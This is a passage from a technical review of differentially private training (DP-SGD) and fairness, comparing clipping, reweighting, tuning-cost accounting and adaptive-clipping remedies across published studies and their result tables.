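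Tuning raised accuracy on all six datasets but removed the extra accuracy gap only on COMPAS. The COMPAS result is weak evidence that tuning improves fairness in general, because the network with reused settings had barely learned anything. It was right 54.6 per cent of the time, and in at least some runs it never predicted a re-arrest. A network that always predicts no re-arrest would be right for about 61 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men, a gap of 11 points, close to the 11.5 measured. Tuning turned the COMPAS network into a working classifier. On MNIST, where the network already worked, tuning raised overall accuracy from 89.8 to 91.9 per cent without narrowing the gap.

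Demelius and colleagues based their significance tests on five training runs per network and did not correct for the number of tests. Chance is still unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Across all the measures, reused settings significantly widened the gap in 29 of 65 comparisons, compared with about three expected by chance alone. However, the comparisons overlap because the same network often appears under more than one measure.

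### How the threshold separates accuracy from AUROC

Because AUROC ignores the decision threshold, usually a score of 0.5, private training can widen an accuracy gap without affecting the AUROC gap.

Private training can widen the accuracy gap between groups without changing the AUROC gap. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have ten people, with one positive case in A and five in B. Without privacy, the model scores every positive case 0.6 and every negative case 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups have an accuracy of 100 per cent and an AUROC of 1. If private training lowers all scores by 0.2, everyone falls below the threshold and is classified as negative. Accuracy drops to 90 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B, a gap of 40 points, but AUROC is still 1 in both. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore full accuracy.

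The result on Adult was very similar. With reused settings and the worst clipping bound, the private network had an AUROC of 81 per cent but never predicted a high income. About 31 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women had a high income, so the network was right about roughly 69 per cent of the men and 88 per cent of the women. The accuracy gap was therefore 19 points, compared with 11 for the ordinary network, while the AUROC gap shrank from 4.8 to 2.1 points. Demographic parity and equalized odds were both perfect because the network made the same prediction for everyone.

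Similar accuracy can also hide a disparity between groups. In the employment data, the ordinary network was almost equally accurate for people with and without difficulty seeing. But when people with jobs and people without jobs were examined separately, its error rates differed between the two groups by up to 42 percentage points. Private training with reused settings raised this difference to 48 points, while the accuracy gap stayed below 1 point. The network probably predicts too often that people who have difficulty seeing don't have jobs.

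### Results across hundreds of settings

Researchers who train only one private network cannot tell whether a gap comes from DP-SGD or from one poorly chosen setting. In the employment data, changing only the clipping bound lowered accuracy from 83 to 66 per cent and widened the accuracy gap from 0.5 to 8.8 points. If Demelius and colleagues had used the worst bound throughout, they would have found a wider accuracy gap on five datasets instead of four.

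Across all the settings compared, the most common result on most of the datasets was that private networks had lower accuracy and a wider gap than ordinary networks. On LSAC, the gap usually stayed about the same. Every dataset also had settings at which private training did not significantly lower accuracy, did not significantly widen the gap, or did neither.

The sweep also gives a practical reason to tune the private network directly. The private network's accuracy gap varied widely across settings that worked well for ordinary training, but was similar across settings that gave the private network itself high accuracy. Tuning for the private network's accuracy alone therefore gives a fairly predictable gap, and Demelius and colleagues see little to gain from tuning for accuracy and fairness together.

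It is less certain whether better tuning could close the remaining gaps, because the search was coarse. The learning rates were a factor of ten apart, and the only batch sizes were 256 and 512. On MNIST, the best private network had a gap of 36 points between 2s and 8s, while the 2019 network had a gap of 21 points with a similar number of 8s and a slightly looser ε of 6.23. Better settings or a better network for this task evidently existed outside the search.

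Both studies also used small networks without pre-training. The tabular networks in the 2025 study had three layers, and the image networks had two convolutional layers. Neither tested the large pre-trained networks or the batches of thousands of examples that Berrada and colleagues used on chest X-rays, where private training at ε = 8 added little disparity. The 2025 study shows that tuning a small network is not a reliable remedy, but it doesn't show what tuning achieves for a large pre-trained one.

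### The privacy cost of tuning

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed how the chosen settings can leak information about the training data. They used a simple classifier trained on 40 points, with one hyperparameter that controlled how heavily to penalize errors. Adding eight outliers to one class changed the best value, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

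Making every trial run private limits the privacy leak but does not remove it. If someone runs an ε-differentially private algorithm m times and publishes the best result, the total privacy loss can be as high as mε. Papernot and Steinke show that this bound cannot be improved in the worst case.

Drawing the number of runs at random greatly reduces what a tuning search can reveal about one person. Suppose one person's record doubles the chance that a training run fails, from 10 to 20 per cent. With exactly ten runs, the chance that all of them fail rises 1,024-fold, which could reveal that the person's record is in the data. If the number of runs instead follows a geometric distribution with a mean of ten, a search in which every run failed probably consisted of a single run, and the chance rises only 2.2-fold. For pure differential privacy, an earlier theorem bounded the total privacy loss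 of such a search at 3ε, and Papernot and Steinke reduced the bound to 2ε with a different distribution. They warn that in practice tuning may double or even triple ε.

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, derived a tighter bound for DP-SGD and attacked the tuning process to measure how much it leaks. The table covers searches with 21 runs on average. The practical attack left the training data and the choice of the best model as they would normally be, while in the worst case the attacker had removed the rest of the training data and manipulated that choice.

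| ε of one run | Earlier bound for the search | Tighter bound | Leakage in the practical attack | Leakage in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 4.3 to 4.7 |

In the practical attack, the whole search leaked less than the guarantee allows for a single run. This is reassuring, but a stronger attack could leak more. The worst case shows that tuning can leak more than a single run does, so it is wrong to report only the ε of the final model. The bound also grows with the length of the search. At ε = 4 per run, even the tighter bound reaches about 11 when the search averages 2,000 runs.

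Neither fairness study gives a convincing total ε that includes tuning. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues estimate a total of 27, made up of 20 for cross-validation (each record helps to train four of the five networks), 2 for the search and 5 for the final training. But they describe the search as both exhaustive and randomized, and the theorem behind the 2 applies only to a random number of randomly chosen trials. Demelius and colleagues state that their ε = 5 excludes tuning. By simple addition, their 384 runs at ε = 5 would total 1,920. Better accounting would lower that figure, but it would still be far too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Demelius and colleagues expect that a properly private search would give similar fairness even if it missed the best setting, because settings with similar accuracy had similar gaps.

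Researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to tune hyperparameters. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, search on a random subset of the data and extrapolate the best values to the full set. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) avoids a separate search for the learning rate by adjusting it during training, using about 1 per cent of the privacy budget. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) tunes on proxy runs that need fewer resources, and counts the resources used in both the search and the final training.

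The usual advice for raising accuracy at a fixed ε is to use larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that these choices increase the measurable leakage from the trained model, so even a full account of ε may miss some of the privacy loss.

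## Remedies that use group labels: separate clipping bounds, reweighting and penalties

Tuning leaves an accuracy gap between groups partly because all groups share one clipping bound, regardless of how large their gradients are. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, a version of DP-SGD that uses the group label of each training example to set a separate bound for each group.

They began with a limit on how badly one private step can distort a group's average gradient. For a group with b_k examples in the batch, and with Laplace noise for simplicity, the expected error is at most

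$$\frac{1}{b_k}\left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}+\sum_{i=1}^{b_k}\max(0,\lVert g_i\rVert-C)\right).$$

The first term comes from noise and the second from clipping. Raising the clipping bound C increases the noise term and reduces the clipping term, so the best C is higher for a group with large gradients. The noise also affects small groups more, because it is divided among fewer examples.

### How DPSGD-F sets the bounds

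Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute each example's gradient and compare its length with a base bound C₀.
2. In each group k, count the gradients that are longer than C₀ and those that are not. Add Gaussian noise to both counts to keep them private.
3. Use the noisy counts to set the group's bound,

$$C_k=C_0\left(1+\frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right),$$

where m_k/b_k is the share of the group's gradients that exceed C₀ and m/b is the share in the whole batch.

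4. Clip each gradient to its group's bound.
5. Sum the clipped gradients, add noise in proportion to the largest group bound, and update the parameters as in DP-SGD.

Suppose a batch has 90 majority examples, 40 of them with gradients longer than C₀, and 10 minority examples, all with gradients longer than C₀. Half the gradients in the batch are then longer than C₀. The minority's share is twice the batch's, so its bound is (1 + 2)C₀ = 3C₀. The majority's share is about 0.89 times the batch's, so its bound is about 1.9C₀.

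The counts use only about 0.01 of ε, because one record changes a single count by 1 and the noise on the counts is large. That noise makes the counts unreliable for small groups. In the digit experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 8, while an average batch held 2.3 images of the digit 8. The published algorithm, if followed literally, could therefore produce negative or very large bounds. Xu and colleagues report that the largest bound was close to 3, so their program presumably limited or smoothed the bounds.

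### Results on handwritten digits

The table gives the accuracy lost to private training, in percentage points, on MNIST with 500 images of the digit 8 and ε = 6.55. DPSGD-F used a base clipping bound of 1.

| Training | All digits | 2s | 8s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| DP-SGD, C = 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Reweighting by group size | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
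| DPSGD-F | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

DPSGD-F cut the accuracy loss on the 8s from 68 points to 4, but most of that improvement did not require group labels. Raising the clipping bound from 1 to 5 for every group recovered 57 points. The learning rate stayed at 0.01, so the larger bound also meant larger steps, and the network with a bound of 1 had probably not trained enough.

The formula for C_k also raises every group's bound. The average bound over all the examples in a batch is always 2C₀ (ignoring noise in the counts), even when the groups are identical. This may be why DPSGD-F also cut the overall accuracy loss from 4.9 to 2.4 points even on MNIST with equal numbers of each digit.

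DP-SGD at C = 3 is the fairest comparison because it adds about as much noise. Relative to that baseline, separate bounds reduced the accuracy loss on the 8s by 16 points and raised it on the 2s by only half a point.

### The census data and the counterexample

Xu and colleagues also trained logistic regression models on two census datasets, with ε between 2.66 and 3.99. The table again gives the accuracy lost, in points, for men and then women.

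| Data | Number of men, women | DP-SGD | Reweighting | DPSGD-F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, balanced sample | 14,000, 14,000 | 5.4, 1.9 | 5.4, 1.9 | 1.4, 0.5 |
| Adult, original | 30,527, 14,695 | 7.4, 2.8 | 7.4, 2.8 | 2.9, 1.6 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273, 30,147 | 15.3, 4.7 | 15.5, 4.6 | 1.6, 0.9 |
| Dutch, unbalanced sample | 30,000, 10,000 | 8.6, 24.0 | 14.2, gain of 2.5 | 2.8, 4.4 |

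In the Adult dataset, men outnumbered women two to one but lost more accuracy, which is the best-known counterexample to the claim that private training always harms the smaller group. But the private classifier was correct for 68.7 per cent of men and 88.4 per cent of women, so it probably predicted a low income for nearly everyone, like one of the networks that Demelius and colleagues trained on Adult. Predicting this way reduces accuracy more for men, and it would also explain why reweighting changed nothing.

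The Dutch data, with almost equal numbers of each sex, provide a better counterexample, but size mattered there too. When the researchers kept only 10,000 women, the women lost 24 points and the men 8.6. (Their text states that men lost more on the census data, which is wrong for this sample.)

Gradient length predicted which group would lose more accuracy better than group size did. At the end of private training, the average gradient length in the original Adult data was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women, while in the unbalanced Dutch sample it was 0.11 for men and 0.52 for women. Reweighting by group size therefore overcorrected in the Dutch sample, while DPSGD-F kept the two groups' accuracy losses within 2 points of each other. The researchers did not report a control for the census data that used a larger clipping bound for both groups, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came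 from longer steps.

### Why ordinary reweighting does not carry over

In non-private training, the usual way to help a rare group is to multiply its loss by a weight. If one group outnumbers another by 12 to 1, a weight of 12 on the smaller group gives them equal influence. In DP-SGD, the effect depends on whether the weight is applied before or after clipping.

Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, point out that weighting a gradient before clipping leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged, because clipping still limits each gradient to C. For the same reason, the weight often has little effect. With C = 1, a weight of 12 lengthens a gradient from 170 to 2,040, but clipping then shortens it to 1, as it would have without the weight. Only gradients shorter than C end up longer. Reducing the weight of the common group may not help either, since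 a gradient of length 23 divided by 12 is still longer than 1 and is clipped to 1 anyway.

A weight of 12 applied after clipping takes full effect, but one record can then change the sum by 12C, so the same ε requires twelve times as much noise. The table shows this for the earlier example of nine majority gradients of (1, 0) and one minority gradient of (0, 10), with z = 0.8.

| Method | Sum of gradients | Noise per coordinate | Majority signal ÷ noise | Minority signal ÷ noise |
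| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | (9, 1) | 0.8 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| Separate bound of 10 for the minority | (9, 10) | 8 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Weight of 12 after clipping | (9, 12) | 9.6 | 0.94 | 1.25 |

No choice of bounds or weights can raise the minority signal above n/z, so it stays at 1.25 standard deviations of the noise in every case. Separate bounds and weights restore the direction of the update, but they do so by weakening the majority's signal to the minority's level. Dividing the majority's clipped gradients by 12 would have the same effect as multiplying the minority's by 12.

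Weakening the majority's training signal to help a minority can still be worthwhile. A majority with thousands of examples can recover over many steps, whereas a minority may never recover from updates that keep pointing the wrong way. On MNIST, reweighting cut the accuracy loss on the 8s from 68 to 15 points but doubled the loss on the 2s.

### Oversampling and synthetic data

Copying the rare examples has the same problem as weighting them. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that using twelve copies of a record multiplies ε by 12, because the copies count as twelve records under group privacy. They also multiply δ by 12, but δ can grow much faster than that under group privacy.

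SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial examples by blending a rare example with one of its nearest neighbours. It is worse for privacy because one person can be the neighbour of many others and influence many artificial examples. With 25 features, five neighbours and one artificial example for each real one, a nominal ε of 1 becomes 213 under the researchers' bound.

Private synthetic data worked better. The researchers first fitted a private model of how the data are distributed, then drew equal numbers of artificial examples from each class and trained an ordinary classifier on them. Drawing more examples uses no more of the privacy budget, because the fitted model is already private.

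They compared this method with three others on eight tabular datasets, with ε from 0.05 to 5. The groups were the classes to be predicted, not demographic groups. The table gives each method's average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Recall is the share of rare cases that a model finds.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on the worse class | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private synthetic data, then ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 |
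| Private logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.89 | 2.20 |
| Private logistic regression with class weights | 3.19 | 2.59 | 2.11 |
| Neural network trained by DP-SGD with class weights | 2.89 | 3.37 | 3.70 |

Class weights slightly improved logistic regression on the rare class, but its AUROC ranked lower. This regression adds noise to the objective instead of clipping gradients, so clipping cannot undo the weights.

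The comparison included no unweighted network trained by DP-SGD, so the neural network's poor ranking does not show that weighting fails in DP-SGD. The private models also used default settings, and the datasets were small, with between 336 and 11,183 records. The most unbalanced dataset had only about 32 records in the rare class. Synthetic data works only with few features and took more than 50 hours of computing.

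### Penalties for unequal harm

In 2021 Tran and colleagues tried changing the loss instead of the clipping. They added two penalties for each group a, based on their formula for the harm done by clipping and noise:

$$\mathcal L(\theta;D)+\sum_a\Big(\gamma_1\big|\langle g_a-g,\;g-\bar g\rangle\big|+\gamma_2\big|\operatorname{Tr}(H_a)-\operatorname{Tr}(H)\big|\Big).$$

The first penalty grows when the part of the gradient that clipping removes would have reduced one group's loss more than the population's. The second grows with the difference in curvature between a group's loss and the population's. The multipliers γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Computing this curvature for a neural network is slow, so the researchers replaced it with the average of 1 − Σf_k², which measures how close the group's examples are to the decision boundary.

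They tested the penalties on eight tabular datasets with a small network, a clipping bound of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 5. With both penalty weights set to 1, the penalties reduced the gap in excessive risk on six of the eight datasets and also improved the private models overall. Smaller weights sometimes had no effect, and larger ones could widen the gap. Searching for good weights uses privacy budget, and the penalties slow training.

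Esipova and colleagues found that on the Adult dataset, the penalties narrowed the gap in loss but widened the gap in accuracy. A network can also reduce the second penalty by becoming less confident in its predictions for the group on which it already performs well.

The penalties also have the same privacy problem as batch normalization, because they depend on averages over many records, and those averages would have to be private too.

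For models that are sensitive to large inputs, Tran and colleagues also proposed normalizing each group's inputs separately. This reduced the gaps, but whoever uses the model must know each person's group to make a prediction. DPSGD-F and the penalties need group labels only during training.

### When people choose their own privacy budgets

Unequal influence can also come from unequal privacy budgets. In *INO-SGD*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider a system in which each person chooses their own privacy budget, ε. Existing methods protect people who choose a small ε by including their records in fewer batches or clipping their gradients more tightly. If people with a stigmatized disease ask for more protection than others, the model learns less about that disease, even if the data contain as many sick people as healthy ones.

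Giving these people more weight would break their privacy guarantee. Keeping only the examples with the highest losses would break it too. If a batch keeps only its top three, a new high-loss example adds one gradient and removes another, so one person can change the sum of gradients by up to 2C instead of the clipping bound C.

INO-SGD avoids this by gradually reducing the weights of the examples with the lowest losses. For example, four people with the same clipping bound, sorted from highest to lowest loss, might have weights of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. If a fifth person joins with the lowest loss, the weights become 1, 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The third and fourth people each gain 0.4 and the newcomer gets 0.2, so the total change is 1. The total is the same wherever the newcomer enters the order. Each person's effect therefore stays within their own bound, and the method needs no more noise than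 before.

On image datasets where no two data owners shared a class, accuracy rose by about 10 points for the owners who asked for more privacy, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, recall fell moderately for owners who asked for less privacy, although one caption in the paper reports no such loss. Having no shared classes makes this an extreme case. Patients with the same disease would probably choose a range of privacy budgets, and the model could learn about the disease from those who chose larger ones.

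INO-SGD needs each person's privacy budget but no group labels. It addresses a different cause of unequal accuracy from the one found in 2019, because ordinary DP-SGD gives everyone the same budget.

### Collecting and using group labels

DPSGD-F can help a group only if the data records who belongs to it. A hospital, for example, would have to collect each patient's ethnicity and keep it with the medical record, and a leak of those records could do more harm than the finished model would. Some patients will decline to answer. Even a request for stronger privacy can suggest that a patient has a certain disease if most such requests come from people who have it.

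Someone must also choose the groups before training. Broad categories can hide a subgroup for which the model is inaccurate, while narrow ones leave too few members of each group in a batch for the noisy counts to be useful. If patients belong to several groups, the method needs a rule for which clipping bound applies.

In areas such as lending and hiring, anti-discrimination law may also bar developers from treating people differently by race or sex during training, even to help a disadvantaged group. Methods that scale all gradients alike avoid these difficulties because they don't need group labels.

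### Does more influence mean more exposure?

DPSGD-F can give a group more influence on the model without weakening anyone's formal privacy guarantee beyond the stated ε, because it scales the noise to the largest clipping bound. In the ten-gradient example, the minority record contributes 1.25 standard deviations of the noise with or without its own bound. Each majority record's contribution falls from 1.25 to 0.13, which makes those records harder to detect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that groups with smaller bounds receive stronger privacy.

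Actual leakage can still differ between groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured it with membership inference. In this attack, an attacker uses a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data. They trained 400 models for each audit, with different records left out, and defined risk as twice the attacker's accuracy minus one, so an attacker who is right 52 per cent of the time gives a risk of 4 per cent. On MNIST without differential privacy, digits that contributed more to the gradient were at greater risk.

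Their remedy, DP-SGD-S, lowers the clipping bound for groups that contribute more. This can conflict directly with DPSGD-F, which raises the bound for groups with many long gradients. The table gives the percentage-point difference in risk between the most and least exposed groups.

| Data | No privacy | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD-S, ε = 10 | Accuracy, DP-SGD and DP-SGD-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
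| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5%, 92.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9%, 84.9% |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7%, 89.6% |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8%, 84.6% |

Ordinary DP-SGD already narrowed the differences in the attacker's accuracy between groups, and DP-SGD-S narrowed them further. The one exception was UTKFace at ε = 1, where the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.27 points, well within the margin of error. Most of these differences are tiny. On Adult, for example, the difference between men and women under DP-SGD was less than 0.2 points.

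DP-SGD-S probably does not always work for the reason given. It estimates each group's contribution from a summed gradient with noise added to every parameter. In the MNIST network, the noise vector would be many times longer than the summed gradient for any one digit, so the clipping bounds can have depended only slightly on each digit's contribution. The differences in risk may have shrunk partly because the network learned less.

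*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* directly tests the effect of more influence by applying five common fairness methods to six real tabular datasets and one artificial one. Reweighting usually lowered the risk of detection slightly in decision trees and neural networks. The smallest subgroups remained more exposed than others under all five methods.

Giving a group a larger weight need not expose its members more. In ordinary training without clipping or noise, if the group depends on parameters of its own, removing one record from a group of n_g people changes the model's score for that person by roughly 1/n_g. A weight of w multiplies the record's influence on those parameters by w, but it also multiplies the influence of everyone else in the group by w, so the two effects cancel. The person is exposed because the group contains few similar people, not because of the weight.

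In the same audit, differential privacy reduced the risk of detection to near chance in most cases, but accuracy fell sharply for some subgroups. On bank-marketing data, private random forests lost 55 points of accuracy on younger customers who had accepted an offer and 43 points on older ones, which left both groups below 5 per cent. Accuracy rose for customers who had declined, so the forests evidently predicted "no" for almost everyone. With reweighting, the losses were still 52 and 43 points.

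## Remedies that do not need group labels

Esipova and colleagues argue that unequal losses arise mainly because clipping changes the direction of the summed gradient. Their remedy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, which shortens the sum but keeps its direction.

### One scaling factor for all gradients

As in DP-SGD, a bound C₀ limits what any example can add to the sum. The method also has an upper threshold Z, which should be longer than most gradients. Each training step works as follows:

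1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Multiply every gradient of length Z or less by C₀/Z.
3. Clip every gradient longer than Z to length C₀.
4. Sum the results, add noise with standard deviation zC₀ and update the parameters as in DP-SGD.
5. Count the gradients longer than τZ, where the tolerance τ is 0.7 or 1. Add noise to the count and divide by the batch size, which gives a noisy share b.
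6. Replace Z with Z·exp(b − 0.1).

Z falls by about 10 per cent if no gradient exceeds the tolerance and rises by about 49 per cent if half of them do. As in DPSGD-F, the noisy count uses almost none of the privacy budget. Steps 3, 5 and 6 are new. An earlier method, DPSGD-Global, kept Z fixed and discarded every gradient longer than Z, which would most hurt groups with long gradients.

In the example with nine majority gradients of (1, 0) and one minority gradient of (0, 10), the method with C₀ = 1 and Z = 10 multiplies every gradient by one tenth. The sum becomes (0.9, 1.0), which points the same way as the original sum, (9, 10). With z = 0.8, the minority signal is 1.25 standard deviations of the noise, the same as under DP-SGD, but the majority signal falls from 11.25 standard deviations to about 1.1.

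Raising the clipping bound to 10 for everyone gave the same two ratios, and this is no coincidence. Steps 2 and 3 together turn each gradient into

$$\bar g_i=\frac{C_0}{Z}\cdot g_i\min\left(1,\frac{Z}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right),$$

which is C₀/Z times the gradient that DP-SGD would produce with a clipping bound of Z. The noise is smaller by the same factor. The method is therefore ordinary DP-SGD with clipping bound Z and learning rate ηC₀/Z, except that Z changes during training.

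The threshold Z settles where about a tenth of the gradients exceed τZ, which is about 26 gradients in a batch of 256. The batches in the digit experiment held only two or three 8s, so all of the 8s could have gradients longer than Z without causing Z to rise. The method therefore does not guarantee that a very rare group keeps its influence on the direction of the update.

### Results against DP-SGD and DPSGD-F

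Esipova and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with five runs each. The table gives the accuracy lost to private training, in percentage points, for the two groups in each dataset.

| Data and groups | ε | DP-SGD | DPSGD-F | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: 2s, 8s | 5.90 | 8.9, 57.9 | 8.5, 24.9 | 6.0, 18.8 |
| CelebA: without glasses, with glasses | 2.49 | 9.3, 15.7 | 4.0, 10.0 | 1.6, 5.2 |
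| Adult: men, women | 3.41 | 10.6, 3.6 | 2.5, 2.7 | −0.1, −0.1 |
| Dutch: men, women | 2.27 | 3.8, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

DPSGD-Global-Adapt lost the least accuracy for every group, and on Adult it matched the non-private network. Its accuracy gap was smaller than DP-SGD's on all four datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers claim statistically significant improvements over DPSGD-F only in accuracy and loss, not in the gap.

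But the researchers did not tune the methods equally. On MNIST and CelebA, DP-SGD and DPSGD-F used a learning rate of 0.01, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt used 0.1. On Adult, the rates were 0.01 and 0.2. In a single step, one example could move the parameters ten or twenty times as far under DPSGD-Global-Adapt as under DP-SGD. The researchers did not try DP-SGD at the higher rates.

Other studies suggest this mattered. The new method recognized 65.5 per cent of the 8s, while plain DP-SGD recognized 77 per cent in 2019 with a larger network and a higher learning rate. DPSGD-F lost 25 points on the 8s here but only 4 in the test by Xu and colleagues.

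### The re-test over many settings

Demelius and colleagues ran DPSGD-Global-Adapt on their six datasets with the same ε and search over settings as DP-SGD. When both methods used identical settings, DPSGD-Global-Adapt did better in most cases on Adult, CelebA and the employment data. On COMPAS it made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. On MNIST it usually matched or raised accuracy but occasionally widened the gap, and on LSAC a few settings made either accuracy or the gap worse.

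The next table shows the accuracy gap between the two groups, in percentage points, for networks with each method's most accurate settings.

| Dataset | No privacy | DP-SGD, tuned | DPSGD-Global-Adapt, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 11.3 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| LSAC | 2.0 | unclear | 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Employment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 5.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| MNIST | 8.8 | 36.3 | 25.6 |

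Demelius and colleagues found that the method significantly reduced the gap only on CelebA and MNIST, although their averages and standard deviations imply that the small reduction on Adult was significant too. On both image datasets, the gap remained much larger than without privacy. They conclude that the method is a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD because it seldom does harm, but that it does not reliably make private models fairer.

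Even the improvement on MNIST may not show an advantage over well-tuned DP-SGD. In the search, DP-SGD's clipping bound was at most 1, while the threshold Z, which acts as the clipping bound in the new method, could rise much higher. Xu and colleagues had already found that raising plain DP-SGD's clipping bound from 1 to 5 recovered most of the accuracy lost on the 8s.

### How an adaptive clipping bound can collapse

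Adaptive clipping, which Galen Andrew and colleagues proposed in 2021, was meant to save users from choosing a clipping bound. After each step, the algorithm updates the bound by the rule

$$C\leftarrow C\cdot\exp\big(\eta_C(b-\gamma)\big),$$

where b is the noisy share of gradients above the current bound, γ is the target share (often one half) and η_C sets the speed of adjustment. DPSGD-Global-Adapt is a close relative with a target of one tenth.

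Gradients shrink as a network learns, so the bound shrinks too. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025), Zhao, Rehn and colleagues illustrate the effect this can have with an algorithm that estimates the mean of a dataset. In the dataset, 60 per cent of the points lie near 0 and 40 per cent near 1, so the true mean is 0.4. Each point's gradient pulls the estimate towards that point, and its size equals the distance between the two.

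When the estimate comes close to 0, the majority's gradients become tiny. Only the minority's gradients, 40 per cent of the total, exceed the bound. That share is below the target of one half, so the bound keeps shrinking. Eventually, clipping reduces the minority's gradients to about the same length as the majority's. Each point then has roughly equal influence, and the estimate goes to 0 because the majority has more points.

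Zhao and colleagues' remedy, bounded adaptive clipping, keeps the clipping bound from falling below a fixed minimum, which has to be large enough. If the points lie exactly at 0 and 1, a minimum of 0.6 gives the correct mean, but a minimum of 0.3 gives 0.2.

The example depends on the target share. Esipova and colleagues used a target of one tenth. At that target, a minority making up 40 per cent of the data would push the bound up until clipping no longer distorted the estimate. The distortion could persist only for a group smaller than about a tenth of the data.

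### Tests of the lower bound

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two image datasets. Fashion MNIST has ten equally common kinds of clothing, and some, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, are easy to confuse. In skewed MNIST, the 8s are again rare, with about 600 images. The table gives accuracy on the worst class, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Automatic clipping rescales every gradient to nearly the same length.

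| Data | ε | Constant bound | Adaptive, no minimum | Automatic | Adaptive, tuned minimum | Adaptive, minimum 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 48.9 | 43.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 2 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 41.5 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 4 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| Skewed MNIST | 1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| Skewed MNIST | 2 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
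| Skewed MNIST | 4 | 72.4 | 64.3 | 73.0 | 78.9 | 77.1 |

The tuned minimum gave the best result in every row, and its average accuracy over the classes was about equal to or slightly better than that of the other methods. Without a minimum, accuracy on the worst digit was lower at ε = 4 than at ε = 2, even though there was less noise at ε = 4. The shrinking bound is a plausible reason.

The tuning was fairer than in most of these comparisons. The researchers implemented every method themselves, searched for the best learning rate for each, and tuned the constant bound. The adaptive method with a tuned minimum had one more setting to search than automatic clipping or adaptive clipping without a minimum. Fixing the minimum at 0.1 removed this advantage, and the method still did better than the three baselines, although the researchers chose 0.1 after seeing results on the same datasets.

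The adaptive baseline, however, differed from the DPSGD-Global-Adapt that Esipova and colleagues had run. Its target was for half of all gradients to be longer than 2.5 times the bound, which keeps the bound far lower than a target of one tenth would. The comparison therefore shows that a low bound can harm the worst class, but not that the original DPSGD-Global-Adapt has this problem.

Improvements for demographic groups were much smaller. On the Adult and Dutch census data, with ε between 0.05 and 0.2, the new method raised accuracy by less than 1 point for either sex compared with a constant bound, and the differences were not significant. Zhao and colleagues also used CelebA portraits to predict whether a person was wearing glasses, and reported good accuracy for both men and women. They used no clinical data, and they compared the private methods only with one another, so the results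 don't show how much accuracy each class lost to privacy.

An extra setting also makes private tuning harder. When the researchers counted the search for settings in the privacy budget on Skewed MNIST, automatic clipping had the highest accuracy on the worst digit at a total ε of 1.7, with 53 per cent against 40 for bounded adaptive clipping. A total ε of 2.9 allowed a longer search, and bounded adaptive clipping then led with 73 per cent, against 70 for the next best method.

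### Smooth clipping on hospital data

*SoftAdaClip* replaces the sharp limit at C with a smooth curve and also adapts C during training. It turns a gradient g into

$$\bar g=g\cdot\tanh\left(\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

The resulting gradient is never longer than C, so the usual privacy guarantee holds. The method is meant to preserve differences in length that ordinary clipping removes. With C = 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 are shortened to 0.79 and 0.82, whereas ordinary clipping would shorten both to 1.

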